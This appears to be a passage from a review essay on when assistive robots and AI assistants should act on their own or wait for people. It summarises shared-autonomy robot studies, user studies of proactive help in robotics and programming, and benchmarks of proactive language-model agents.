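| Arm's position and movement | Cost if the left cup is wanted | Cost if the right cup is wanted | Average at 50% for each cup | Average at 88% for the right cup |
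|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from both cups: stay still | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Far from both cups: move forward | 10.3 | 10.3 | **10.3** | 10.3 |
| Far from both cups: move towards the right cup | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | **10.1** |
| Midway between the cups: stay still | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** | 5.0 |
| Midway between the cups: move towards the right cup | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | **4.7** |

When the robot can't tell which cup the user wants, it moves forward if the arm is far away, since that brings the arm closer to both cups. Once the arm is midway between them, moving towards one cup means moving away from the other, so the robot stays still. It moves towards the right cup only when that cup's probability is above 75%. A blending robot that was equally unsure would stay still in both positions.

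In the feeding experiment, users of this system said the robot helped most at the start, when it turned the fork the right way and brought it close to all the bites. That was also the most time-consuming part of the task.

### Assuming that the answer is about to arrive

Calculating the best plan exactly is impractical because the robot would have to consider everything the user might do next and how each input would change its estimate of the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called *hindsight optimisation*, in which the robot chooses its next movement as if the user's goal will be certain one step later. An earlier system by Hauser, which also helped with several goals at once, planned as if it would get no more information about the goal.

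The shortcut treats the goal as known from the next step on, whatever the robot does now, so the robot never acts to gain information. The robot can also wait too long. In the table, staying still midway between the cups has a penalty of 5 points only if the user's next input shows which cup they want. If the user gives several ambiguous inputs first, the real penalty is higher.

Javdani and colleagues accept this shortcut for two reasons. First, the user is normally steering all the time, so the robot gets information without any effort. Research on other problems has found that in such cases the shortcut performs about as well as methods that plan to gather information. Second, they expect that people would be frustrated by a robot that kept testing them or worked against them to learn more.

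Both reasons depend on the user continuing to steer. If the user lets go while the arm is midway between the cups, expecting the robot to finish, the robot in our example stays where it is, and each could then be waiting for the other.

### Faster, but with "a mind of its own"

Javdani and colleagues compared their system, hindsight optimisation, with blending in a study of ten people who had experience in robotics but had not used either system. With each system, participants used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass once each. Half of the participants used blending first.

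People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). They noticed that they were faster, but when asked whether they would like to use each method, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. On another scale, where 1 meant a preference for blending and 7 a preference for hindsight optimisation, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people in general prefer blending, but it also provides no evidence that the extra speed made them prefer hindsight optimisation.

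Participants felt more in control with blending. One complained that hindsight optimisation, the faster system, seemed to have "a mind of its own", and others said they had to compensate for its unexpected movements. Joystick recordings show that some people let the robot do most of the task and nudged it towards the right object, while others, who tended to prefer blending, often steered against it. One participant disliked hindsight optimisation at first but slightly preferred it by the end, so people may come to like it more than a short session suggests.

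Preferences also depended on the task. In the 2017 experiments, people again showed no clear preference when picking up objects, but they preferred hindsight optimisation for the harder task of feeding. This fits the earlier results with HERB, where everyone wanted the aggressive setting when the task was hard and the robot was right.

Javdani and colleagues also tried the method with a person and a robot working side by side. The person wrapped boxes while the robot stamped different ones. Hindsight optimisation reduced the time people spent idle and the time they spent in collision with the robot, but it didn't consistently make the whole job faster. The robot that waited to identify a single goal could use better motion-planning software and move more quickly. Waiting can therefore help in ways besides providing more information, if a definite goal lets the assistant use a better tool.

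### When the goal is not on the list

All of these robots choose from a list of known goals. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of those goals add up to one, even if the user wants something that isn't on the list. If the list contains only the two cups and the user is reaching for a napkin beside the right one, three pushes to the right will still raise the probability of the right cup to 95%.

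In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) have the robot check whether any goal it knows explains the user's input well. If none does, the robot gives back control and watches the user do the task without its help. It then learns the new goal and adds it to its list. In their tests, the robot still performed well when it already knew the goal, and did better than earlier systems when it didn't.

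The robot should clearly wait here, because helping would delay the user and distort the movements it needs to learn from. But the user has to complete at least one task alone to provide the example, which is demanding for someone who finds steering difficult.

### Choosing what the joystick controls

A robot can also make the user's next input more informative. Suppose the two cups are at the same height, one on the left and one on the right. If the joystick is set to raise and lower the hand, the user will do much the same thing whichever cup they want. If it is set to move the hand left and right, the user's first push will probably show which cup they want.

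Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built a system that finds the most revealing mode. For each movement the user could control, such as left and right, the robot simulates a short push in both directions and predicts its own belief afterwards. It then gives the movement a score:

D = w × (highest probability × gap × separation) + (1 − w) × long-term spread

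- The highest probability is that of the most likely goal after the simulated push.
- The gap is the difference between the two most likely goals.
- The separation is the sum of the differences between every pair of goals.
- The long-term spread measures how quickly the goals' probabilities would move apart if the push continued.
- The weight w balances the short term against the long term, and Gopinath and Argall set it to 0.5.

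For each mode, the robot adds up the scores for both directions of every movement, then switches to the mode with the highest total. If a push to the left or right would change the belief in the two cups from 50:50 to 90:10, the first bracket is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. If a push up or down would leave the belief at 50:50, the bracket is zero. The score is a rule of thumb because it gives both directions the same weight. An exact calculation of the expected information would weight each direction by how likely the user is to push that way.

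The robot does not move the arm to gain this information, and in the pilot study it changed the mode only when the user pressed a button to request the change. Eight people took part, using both a joystick with five modes and a headrest with seven. In one task they reached for one of five objects, and in the other they poured out the contents of a cup and put it down in a chosen place. Throughout, the robot helped by blending its own commands with the user's, so the clearer the user's goal, the more it would help.

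People using the headrest pressed significantly fewer buttons when they could request a mode. People using the joystick changed modes by hand less often when they could request one, but the requests offset that reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 92.5% of attempts when they could request a mode and 97.9% when they couldn't, a difference based on only 14 failures.

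The robot's average share of control rose only from 0.25 to 0.27, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the pilot is weak evidence that the robot understood people sooner. Some of the saving with the headrest may instead have come from requests jumping straight to a mode that might otherwise take several presses to reach.

Participants strongly preferred having the option to ask the robot to choose a mode, but only half found it user-friendly. The robot took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose. Participants also often requested a mode and then switched out of it without moving the arm, so the robot learned nothing. Gopinath and Argall suspect that these participants didn't understand how their steering would help the robot, and they recommend more training and a clearer explanation of each choice.

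### Teaching people to steer more clearly

Dragan and colleagues tried such training with HERB. Four beginners practised reaching for one of two objects while the robot displayed the goal it predicted and how probable it considered that goal. They learned to exaggerate their movements, swinging wide to the left for the object on the left instead of taking the direct path.

The researchers scored the robot's predictions from −1, for confidently wrong, to 1, for confidently right, with 0 for an even split. Training raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.27. The increase was statistically significant but may be too small to improve the robot's help. HERB's joints differ from a person's, so the exaggerated movements were hard to make. Four other people practised with a simulated robot that had human-like joints, and their average rose from 0.21 to 0.42.

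Assistance games predict this kind of teaching, in which the person gives up a little efficiency to be understood. The results suggest that people can quickly learn to teach this way, but that a difficult control can prevent them from using what they have learned. People who need an assistive arm usually have the most limited controls, so they may find it hardest to send clear signals.

### Moving to see how someone reacts

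Some robots do act in order to learn. Javdani and colleagues describe 2016 work by Sadigh and colleagues, who planned an autonomous car's movements by predicting how other drivers would respond. The car could influence those drivers and infer something about their state of mind from their reactions. For example, a car might edge towards the next lane to find out whether the driver there will make room.

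A robot arm could do the same by leaning towards the cup on the right to see whether the user objects. That might reveal which cup the user wants sooner than waiting for another push, but it has drawbacks that choosing a control mode doesn't have. If the user wants the cup on the left, they have to correct the arm's movement. The robot also needs to know how people with each goal react to being led, or it may assume that a user who goes along out of politeness wants the cup on the right.

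Probing seems easier to justify when the other person has no reason to send a signal, as on a road, where drivers may pay little attention to one another. The user of a robot arm is already sending signals through the joystick, so probing adds less information.

### Showing the user what the robot believes

HERB's users couldn't tell from its movement whether it had understood them. The problem is worst when two objects are close together, because the most efficient path towards one is also a good path towards the other. Users may keep steering when they could have let go, or not notice that the robot has guessed wrongly until the arm has gone some way towards the wrong object.

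Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, programmed a robot to move in a way that reveals its guess. They score how clearly a movement does this with the same kind of likelihood model that robots use to interpret people:

legibility = log P(movement | predicted goal) − log P(movement | most easily confused other goal)

Suppose that someone who wants the left cup would move straight ahead with probability 0.30, and someone who wants the right cup would do so with probability 0.28. Moving straight ahead then has a legibility of only 0.07. Curving out to the left, with corresponding probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, has a legibility of 2.3, even though it is less likely under either goal. The robot chooses the movement with the best combination of legibility and progress towards the predicted object, and engineers set the weight given to legibility.

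The robot also blends its command with the user's. The user's share starts at 60% and can fall to 20%, but only when the robot is more than 60% sure of the goal and the arm is getting close to it. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes full control and keeps moving towards its best guess of the goal.

Liu and colleagues first tested this with 20 people who steered a dot on a screen towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each attempt, the program paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, little better than chance, compared with 96% when the emphasis on legibility was medium and 99% when it was high. The high setting didn't improve ratings of how well the person and robot worked together, and some participants found it too assertive.

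Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, they put 27% less effort into steering, and their average rating of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. The task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9) because the arm followed a less direct path. The extra time is probably worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring, though the study did not ask people with motor impairments.

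The experiments used two targets in almost the same direction, where ordinary motion reveals least about which one is the goal, so legible motion may help less with other arrangements. On a crowded table, there might also be no path that points clearly to one object. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion should make such a mistake easier to see, but they acknowledge that the mistake could also be harder to resist if the robot has a large share of control.

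Legible motion also changes what the robot can learn from the user. If the user can see the robot's guess and steers against it, that is strong evidence that the guess is wrong. The robot treats letting go as permission to continue, although it is as ambiguous as any other lack of response after help.

### When the user's goal is a poor one

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) challenges our assumption so far that a robot should help with whatever the user is trying to do, because users sometimes choose badly. Someone might steer towards a grasp that will let the object slip, or put a heavy item on top of a fragile one, and a robot that infers the goal perfectly will help them make the mistake.

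If the robot overrules the user, they may stop trusting it and eventually stop using it. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate both the user's goal and their *adaptability*, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal after seeing the robot pursue it. The robot starts to move towards the better object and monitors the user's joystick input. If the user follows, the robot continues. If they keep steering the other way, it infers that they are unlikely to adapt and helps them with their own choice.

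In the study, reaching the better object was worth 11 points and reaching the other was worth 10. Each step on which the robot clearly disagreed with the person lost 0.32 points. Insisting was therefore worthwhile only if the person gave way within about three steps, because four would lose 1.28 points and the better object was worth only one point more.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the method with 51 people who used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better choice. One group's robot always followed the person, another's always went for the better bottle, and the third group used the robot that adapted.

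Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 went along with its choice in at least one of three attempts, and nine did so in the last. Only two of the 17 people whose robot always followed them changed bottles. People rated their trust in the adaptive robot at 3.9 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than for the robot that ignored them. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of people whose robot always followed them, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

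The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, so most people probably had little reason to care which came first. The researchers had also told them that the robot might not follow their inputs. The study shows that people will give up a weak preference to a robot without losing much trust in it, but it doesn't show that they would do so for a choice that mattered to them. The robot also had the right goal only because the researchers had decided which bottle was better. In practice, a robot that is wrong about the best goal could lead people away from a good one just as easily.

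Simulations also showed that some users who never adapted to the robot lost their choice of object. They began by steering straight ahead, which suited both goals, so their early inputs were ambiguous. By the time the robot had learned that they would not adapt, it was already close to the object it preferred and continued towards it.

When a robot leads the user, the user's later inputs also become harder to interpret. The adaptive model allows for the user's goal to change, but it can't distinguish a user who was persuaded from one who gave up.

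### Letting the user set the robot's share

Engineers can let the user choose the robot's share of control instead of having the robot calculate it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave 24 people a dial that set α anywhere from 0 to 1 while they steered a robot arm with a joystick. The robot had the correct target from the start, so its help was never based on a wrong guess. The arm moved only while the person was using the joystick.

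In a test without the dial, participants tried several fixed settings but weren't told the values. They could usually tell two settings apart when the robot's share differed by 0.2 or more. As the robot's share increased, the arm took a shorter path, but people's *sense of agency*, the feeling that their own actions were causing the movement, became weaker. The correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52. In some attempts, the arm came close to the shortest path and people still felt at least neutral about their agency, so a short path and a sense of agency don't always conflict.

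Each person then used the dial in eight attempts to pick up either a tall bottle or a golf ball on a tee. Their average setting was close to 0.5 in 54% of attempts and close to 1 in 20%. They turned the robot's help off in only 5%. In two-thirds of attempts, they never changed the setting after starting.

The dial started at 0.5 on every attempt, and some people may have left it there because adjusting it while steering took too much attention. The results are therefore weak evidence that half is the share people want. They suggest that a user-controlled setting would need a well-chosen starting value, since many users may never change it.

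None of this is direct evidence of what people with disabilities would choose. Collier and colleagues recruited from the general public and note that disabled people may experience agency differently. They also describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full automation required much less effort, but those who steered by hand were more satisfied at the end.

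A robot might be able to protect the user's sense of agency without a dial. Collier and colleagues measured the angle between the direction in which a person pushed the joystick and the direction in which the arm moved. People tended to feel less in control when the angle was larger. A robot can calculate this angle continuously, so it could reduce its share of control whenever the angle gets too large, even if it has high confidence in its prediction of the user's goal.

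## User studies of who should start

Letting the user adjust how strongly a robot helps doesn't determine which of them starts. The strongest evidence against waiting comes from robot experiments that varied who started, in which most participants preferred a robot that helped unprompted. Studies of programmers have had more mixed results.

### Setting a tray with a robot

In 2016, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, compared three rules for when a robot should help. Eighteen people sat across a table from a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and arranged objects on a tray to match a picture. At least one object lay where only the robot was allowed to pick it up. Everyone worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order:

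- The on-request robot acted only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?"
- The reactive robot predicted the next steps of the task and helped if the person took longer than expected to complete one.
- The proactive robot moved an object whenever it could do so without conflicting with what the person was doing.

The reactive robot came closest to waiting, because it kept observing and stepped in only when it saw signs of difficulty. It was also the least popular:

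| Robot | Its average number of actions (four-object task, six-object task) | People who ranked it first | People who ranked it last |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-request | About half of all actions | 4 | 3 |
| Reactive | 1.2, 1.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Proactive | 2.2, 3.0 | 13 | 1 |

In a separate question, 12 of the 18 participants preferred to let the robot take the initiative, and six preferred to control it. People finished both tasks sooner and spent less time idle with the proactive robot than with the on-request one. In the four-object task, people also moved at the same time as the robot more often when it was proactive than when it was reactive.

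People disliked the reactive robot, which did little more than the minimum the task required. One participant complained that it "would only complete actions that I was unable to complete", and others called it lazy or hesitant. Speed doesn't explain the dislike, since people took about as long with it as with the proactive robot, partly because people move objects much faster than a PR2. Participants preferred controlling the timing themselves to working with the reactive robot, but most liked the proactive robot best.

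The set-up favoured starting early. The robot had the final layout of every tray in advance, so it could learn nothing about the goal by watching. Waiting could show only whether the person needed help. Participants also had to record each step on a tablet, which gave them something useful to do while the robot moved.

### Slower help that people still preferred

Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave eighteen adults a harder task: building a seven-layer tower from toy bricks, following a sequence of colours they had seen for 30 seconds. Each layer needed four bricks of one colour, three within reach and one on the far side of the table. Participants built one tower alone, one with a small wheeled robot that helped on request, and one with the same robot helping unprompted. An operator at a nearby desk drove the robot, but participants believed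 that it was autonomous and that the operator was only monitoring it.

Twelve people (67%) preferred the proactive robot, five preferred the one that helped on request, and one preferred working alone. With so few people, the 12-to-5 split could be due to chance. Both kinds of help made the task significantly slower, because people waited for the robot instead of fetching the brick themselves. But people found the task less tiring, rating its physical demands at 1.6 out of 7 with the proactive robot and 3.2 alone. Hindsight optimisation, by contrast, made people faster but didn't make them prefer it.

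Even the proactive robot waited for the person to place the first brick of a layer before fetching the fourth. The operator already knew the colour sequence, but a robot that didn't could have followed the same rule, because the first brick shows what colour the others should be. The study is therefore better evidence against making people ask than against waiting for an informative action.

Arreghini and colleagues say a 2017 version of the tray study found that most people preferred to control the robot's timing. They attribute their different result to the harder task and smoother interaction. But in the 2016 rankings, most people chose the proactive robot, so the two experiments seem to agree.

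A third study, *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that people preferred a robot that decided when to help over one they had to instruct at every step, even though they were more afraid of it.

### Waiting for a request that never comes

A helper that acts only on request can't help someone who doesn't ask. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025) measured how long people put off asking. Twenty people assembled a 32-piece puzzle while a robot arm passed them parts. The researchers had hidden one piece in a cardboard box, so participants would need help to find it. Participants could call a remote human assistant at any time by saying "NEED HELP".

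Participants took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask for help after realising they needed it. Four took more than three minutes, and two never asked. On average, people showed signs of needing help for 28% of the task. Two participants didn't finish, and another two finished without the missing piece. In interviews, 13 said they had worried about bothering the assistant and seven about being judged.

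Seventeen participants said they would not have these worries about asking a robot. They were only imagining one, but the tower study gives some evidence of what people do in practice. In that study, 88% of participants asked the on-request robot to fetch a brick at least five times, but only half ever asked it for a reminder of the next colour. Participants also couldn't ask for help with errors they hadn't noticed, and they thought they had made six in total when they had made ten.

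An assistant that keeps watching can offer help before anyone asks. In the puzzle study, people paused or looked around for about five minutes on average before they began actively searching for a solution, and those behaviors might justify an offer of help. But nine participants worried that a robot would step in too soon, and seven wanted hints instead of complete help. They didn't want to have to ask, but they also wanted time to solve the problem themselves.

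### Helping two people at once

In a group, an assistant also has to work out whether anyone is talking to it. In *When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026), 28 pairs of people tried to solve four puzzles in an escape room with a child-sized humanoid robot. For half of the pairs, the robot gave scheduled hints but otherwise responded only when someone said its name. For the others, it responded to everything anyone said and spoke up after 90 seconds without interaction.

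The proactive robot averaged 98 exchanges with participants, compared with 29 for the reactive one. Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the reactive robot completed the room, compared with ten of the 14 with the proactive one. The published p-value for the difference in completion rates is 0.077, which matches a test that counts all 56 people separately. But both members of a pair succeed or fail together, and comparing pairs gives a p-value of about 0.33, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

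The results varied with people's experience. Those who had used language models took about 10 minutes on the second puzzle with the reactive robot and 15 with the proactive one. The robot had no special information about that puzzle, so much of what it said may have been a distraction. In the third puzzle, where people had to identify robots by name, those with experience of robots took about 10 minutes with the reactive robot and 4 with the proactive one. Vitry and colleagues suggest that this group was faster with the proactive robot because it heard their guesses and could confirm them.

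People without robot experience rated the proactive robot as more competent and felt less uncomfortable with it than with the reactive one. Those with experience rated the reactive robot as more intelligent. Introverts considered the proactive robot more competent, while extroverts found the reactive one more likeable. Vitry and colleagues conclude that people who are uneasy in a situation want a robot to take the lead, and those who are comfortable want to lead it themselves. This is plausible, but the study made many comparisons between small groups, and some of those comparisons would probably have shown a difference by chance.

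### Timing offers to programmers

Programming assistants have to choose their moments more carefully, because a programmer may be concentrating on a problem that isn't visible in the code. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, built a chat assistant that offered suggestions according to these rules:

- It offers nothing while the programmer is typing, using the chat or looking at an earlier suggestion.
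- It makes an offer after the programmer has been idle for five seconds, but at least 20 seconds must have passed since the last suggestion or chat.
- It makes an offer immediately if the programmer runs code that produces an error.
- If the programmer starts typing before a suggestion is ready, the assistant discards it.

Each offer showed up to three one-line summaries, which the programmer could expand or ignore. The five-second limit came from a pilot with four people. Like LookOut's model of reading time, the limit is a way to estimate when someone is free to consider an offer, but not what they want.

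Sixty-five students each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard version followed the rules above, and another could also preview its changes in the code. A "persistent" version waited only five seconds between offers instead of 20 and displayed five suggestions instead of three:

| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed over ordinary chat | People who preferred it to ordinary chat |
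|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With previews | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant, so people accomplished more even with the version that many found "distracting" and "annoying". Chen and colleagues had also removed some guidance from the persistent version's prompt, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent. The result still fits Empower's user study, in which most people preferred the assistant that made fewer suggestions.

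The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of taking the initiative, because the proactive assistants could also read the programmer's code. Users of the ordinary chat assistant had to describe or paste the relevant parts, and some participants gave this difference as their reason for preferring the proactive version. A fairer comparison would have given every assistant the code and varied only who started the conversation.

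### Interruption in the laboratory and at work

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that comparison. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each. One version responded only to requests. Another could also send messages and edit the code unprompted. The third could do the same, but it displayed its own cursor and status to show what it was doing.

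Completion times did not differ significantly. People interpreted each response from the proactive versions in about 19 seconds instead of 35, but many of those responses were brief acknowledgements or offers of help. On a seven-point scale of disruption, the request-only version scored 1.6, the proactive version 4.6, and the proactive version with a visible cursor 3.8. The difference between the two proactive versions wasn't statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that seeing the assistant at work makes it less disruptive.

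The proactive assistants intervened 398 times. Users engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged most often after pasting or changing several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). They ignored about half of the assistants' comments on newly finished blocks of code, often because the comments added little.

Pauses were a poor guide to when programmers wanted help. The assistant could offer help after 30 seconds without activity, on the assumption that the programmer was stuck or had little on their mind. Participants said they were usually thinking hard at those moments and would rather ask if they couldn't find the answer themselves. Chen and colleagues' assistant made offers after much shorter pauses, yet most people liked it, possibly because it showed specific suggestions that were easy to ignore, whereas a general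 offer of help is useless until the user replies.

Some participants also felt that the proactive assistants took over. One described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program, and others worried that they no longer understood their own code. Test results and completion times don't measure these losses of control and understanding, which may matter more in software that someone has to maintain for years.

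Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied interruptions in everyday work. Fifteen professional developers used a proactive assistant in a JetBrains editor for five days on their own projects. It could offer to improve their code at three points:

- After a commit, when the developer had saved a finished set of changes, they opened 52% of its offers.
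- After an ambiguous request to the editor's AI, they opened 46%.
- After they had declined an AI edit, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%.

The pattern stayed stable over the five days, although the number of active machines fell from 18 to eight. Developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to code in chats the assistant had started, compared with 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. They may have opened their own chats for harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that unprompted help is easier to use. Developers can also open an offer without finding it useful, and only 27% of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable.

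### Known goals and open goals

These findings may differ because some helpers had more left to learn about the person's goal than others. When the goal is already clear, the helper learns little from the person's next action, and waiting mainly delays the help. In the worked example with the programmer, an editor that was certain of the goal would gain 10 points by acting immediately and 9 by waiting for another line. When the goal is unclear, acting early risks both a mistake and an interruption, so the next action may be worth waiting for.

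The tray and tower tasks had fixed goals, and in both studies most people preferred the robot that started unprompted. In programming, help was most welcome when the next goal was fairly clear. After an error, for example, the programmer almost certainly wants to fix it. In Pu and colleagues' study, four disruptions happened during debugging, compared with 18 while people were writing new code, although debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions. An assistant can also tell from a commit what the developer was trying to do, but from a declined edit it can often tell only that its last guess was wrong or unwelcome.

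This is an interpretation, because none of these experiments varied only the uncertainty about the goal. Baraglia and colleagues gave all three robots the same knowledge of the task, and Arreghini and colleagues' operator knew every colour sequence. Vitry and colleagues' robot didn't know the puzzle solutions in either condition. Chen and colleagues varied how often suggestions appeared, and Pu and colleagues varied who started and how visible the assistant was. Kuo and colleagues' three occasions probably differed in how clear the goal was, but also in how busy or frustrated the developer was. The earlier experiment with HERB varied whether the robot was right, but not how much it could learn by waiting.

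Other explanations fit the same results. People finish a piece of work when they commit code, so they may welcome an offer then simply because they have attention to spare. A robot that fetches a brick saves a person physical effort and needs little of their attention, whereas a programmer has to read and judge a suggestion. In *Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks*, Schulz, Kratzer and Toussaint (2018) also found that people's preferences depended on the kinds of action a task involved.

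Waiting passively isn't always the best choice when a person's goal is unclear. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out that a person's early actions may suit several goals, which makes watching unreliable. It proposes that the robot steer the person towards situations where their next choice will reveal more. This risks changing the goal the robot is trying to discover. In *Visual Proactivity* (2026), 30 people were free to choose their own routes as they moved around a room with a mobile robot. In one trial, the robot's movement prompted a person to change course, without the robot having to ask which of two destinations they preferred.

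A direct test could adapt the tray task. In half the trials, the robot would know the final layout, and in the other half it would have to choose among several equally likely layouts. In each case, it would either start immediately or wait until the person had placed one object that ruled out most of the alternatives. If the interpretation is right, when the robot knows the layout, people should do better if it starts immediately, and when it doesn't, they should do better if it waits.

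## Language-model agents that watch before they help

Suppose our programmer asks an agent to move an app's user accounts from a file to a server, then goes to lunch. The agent may change thirty files before anyone checks the result, so a wrong guess at the start does far more damage than a wrong suggestion in grey text. Waiting is also less useful, because a user who has delegated the whole task takes no further steps the agent could learn from. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this problem in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which is about the coding agent in the Cursor editor. Users currently respond within an hour of most edits, but on longer tasks an agent may hear from them only every few hours. That feedback should be clearer because the user is judging a finished result, but it comes after the agent has done the work.

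An agent in this position has to either ask early or start with work that is useful for every version of the goal, like the robot that makes the pie crust first. Waiting is more useful before the user has delegated anything, because the agent can watch them work, infer a task it could take over and offer to do it.

### Watching a simulated phone

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* tests such agents on a simulated phone with nine apps, including email, messages, a calendar and a shop. A language model plays the user. To send a message, it has to open the app and find the conversation, as a person would, while the assistant can call any app's functions directly. In one example, the user has a half-finished shopping list when a flatmate texts that they are out of soap, and the assistant could offer to add soap to the list.

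The user moves first in every turn. The assistant sees what the user did, along with any new notifications, and can look through the apps with read-only tools. It then either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant gets the tools it needs to make changes, carries out the task and goes back to watching. If the user rejects, it goes back to watching immediately. Each run lasts at most ten turns.

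The researchers tested seven models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on 143 tasks. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-5 mini as the user:

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals the user accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
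| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded equally often, but Claude made a third fewer proposals. GPT-5 made more than twice as many as Claude and succeeded less often. Results also varied a lot between runs. Claude succeeded in at least one of four runs on 61% of the tasks, but in all four on only 18%.

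Small models often found a suitable task and then failed to carry it out. The user accepted nearly two-thirds of Qwen's proposals, yet Qwen's success rate was under 20%. Each model chose when to propose a task, and the researchers didn't compare longer and shorter waits for the same model, so the results don't show how much waiting contributed to success.

### Proposals that come too early

The simulated user sometimes looked for more information instead of accepting or rejecting a proposal. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals, 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of Gemma's. Most of these proposals were still unresolved when the run ended after ten turns, so longer runs might have produced more acceptances. The user sees only the beginning of a new email in a notification, while the assistant gets the full text, so the assistant might correctly propose adding a meeting to the calendar before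 the user has read enough to judge the idea. Waiting until the user opens the email would help here, even if the assistant is already sure of the goal.

Newer models also tend to step in too early. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people judge 8,000 responses from ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At each point in a fictional person's week, a model saw the events so far, searched that person's apps, databases and files, and then took one action or none. The judges rejected 3,575 responses, and 61% of those were premature or went too far. Premature help was almost three times as common as late help.

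The two best models also took no action most often. Judges approved 73% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's responses and 70% of Claude Opus 5.5's. These models stayed silent 30% and 32% of the time, respectively, and the judges agreed with that choice at least three-quarters of the time. Seven of the other eight models stayed silent no more than 5% of the time.

Pei and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 623 points that both faced. The older model stepped in much more often. As a result, the share of its responses that were acceptable help was 6 percentage points higher, but the share that were acceptable silences was 21 percentage points lower.

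Gemini 3.8 Flash used an average of 17 commands before a silence that the judges approved, slightly more than before an approved action. A language-model agent can often resolve its uncertainty by reading what the user has already written, without asking or waiting. Judges approved 59% of reminders when the model had found relevant records or files to read, compared with 41% when it hadn't. The gap shrank to about 9 percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments and accounted for differences between models.

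The judges rated each moment separately, so a model got credit for staying silent at the right time but not for giving better help later based on what it learned.

### Predicting the result of holding back

The shop assistant in *See, Foresee, Act* predicts the results of five possible actions, including holding back, before it chooses one. It chose the preferred action in 63.7% of 509 test scenes, compared with 45.4% when it had to choose without predictions.

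The researchers then removed only the prediction for holding back. The assistant could still hold back, and its instructions still described this as a valid choice, but its accuracy fell to 47.9%. Removing one of the five predictions therefore eliminated about 86% of the benefit of having them. This suggests that an assistant needs both the option to wait and an estimate of what waiting would achieve. But the missing prediction may also have confused the model, whichever action was right.

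GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two older general-purpose models, scored 69.0% and 69.7%, so a more capable model may need less help from explicit predictions. The scenes were synthetic, and the "preferred" actions came from retail rules, language models and sales experts rather than from what customers did next. Salespeople and customers may also disagree about when a salesperson should speak.

### Learning when to speak from simulated people

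Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a small model to better decide when to speak. They used GPT-4.1 to create a week of activities for each of 1,000 simulated people with varied ages, jobs and homes. At points during each week, an assistant proposed help, and the simulated person said whether it was welcome, why, and how they would have liked the assistant to offer it. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

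The model's score measured how often its choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated person would accept. The right choice can change within a single activity. Someone cooking might welcome a message while washing their hands but not while chopping vegetables. The model scored 0.140 before training, 0.393 after it learned to imitate good replies, and 0.817 when it also learned which kinds of preference, such as timing or how much control the person wanted to keep, mattered in each situation.

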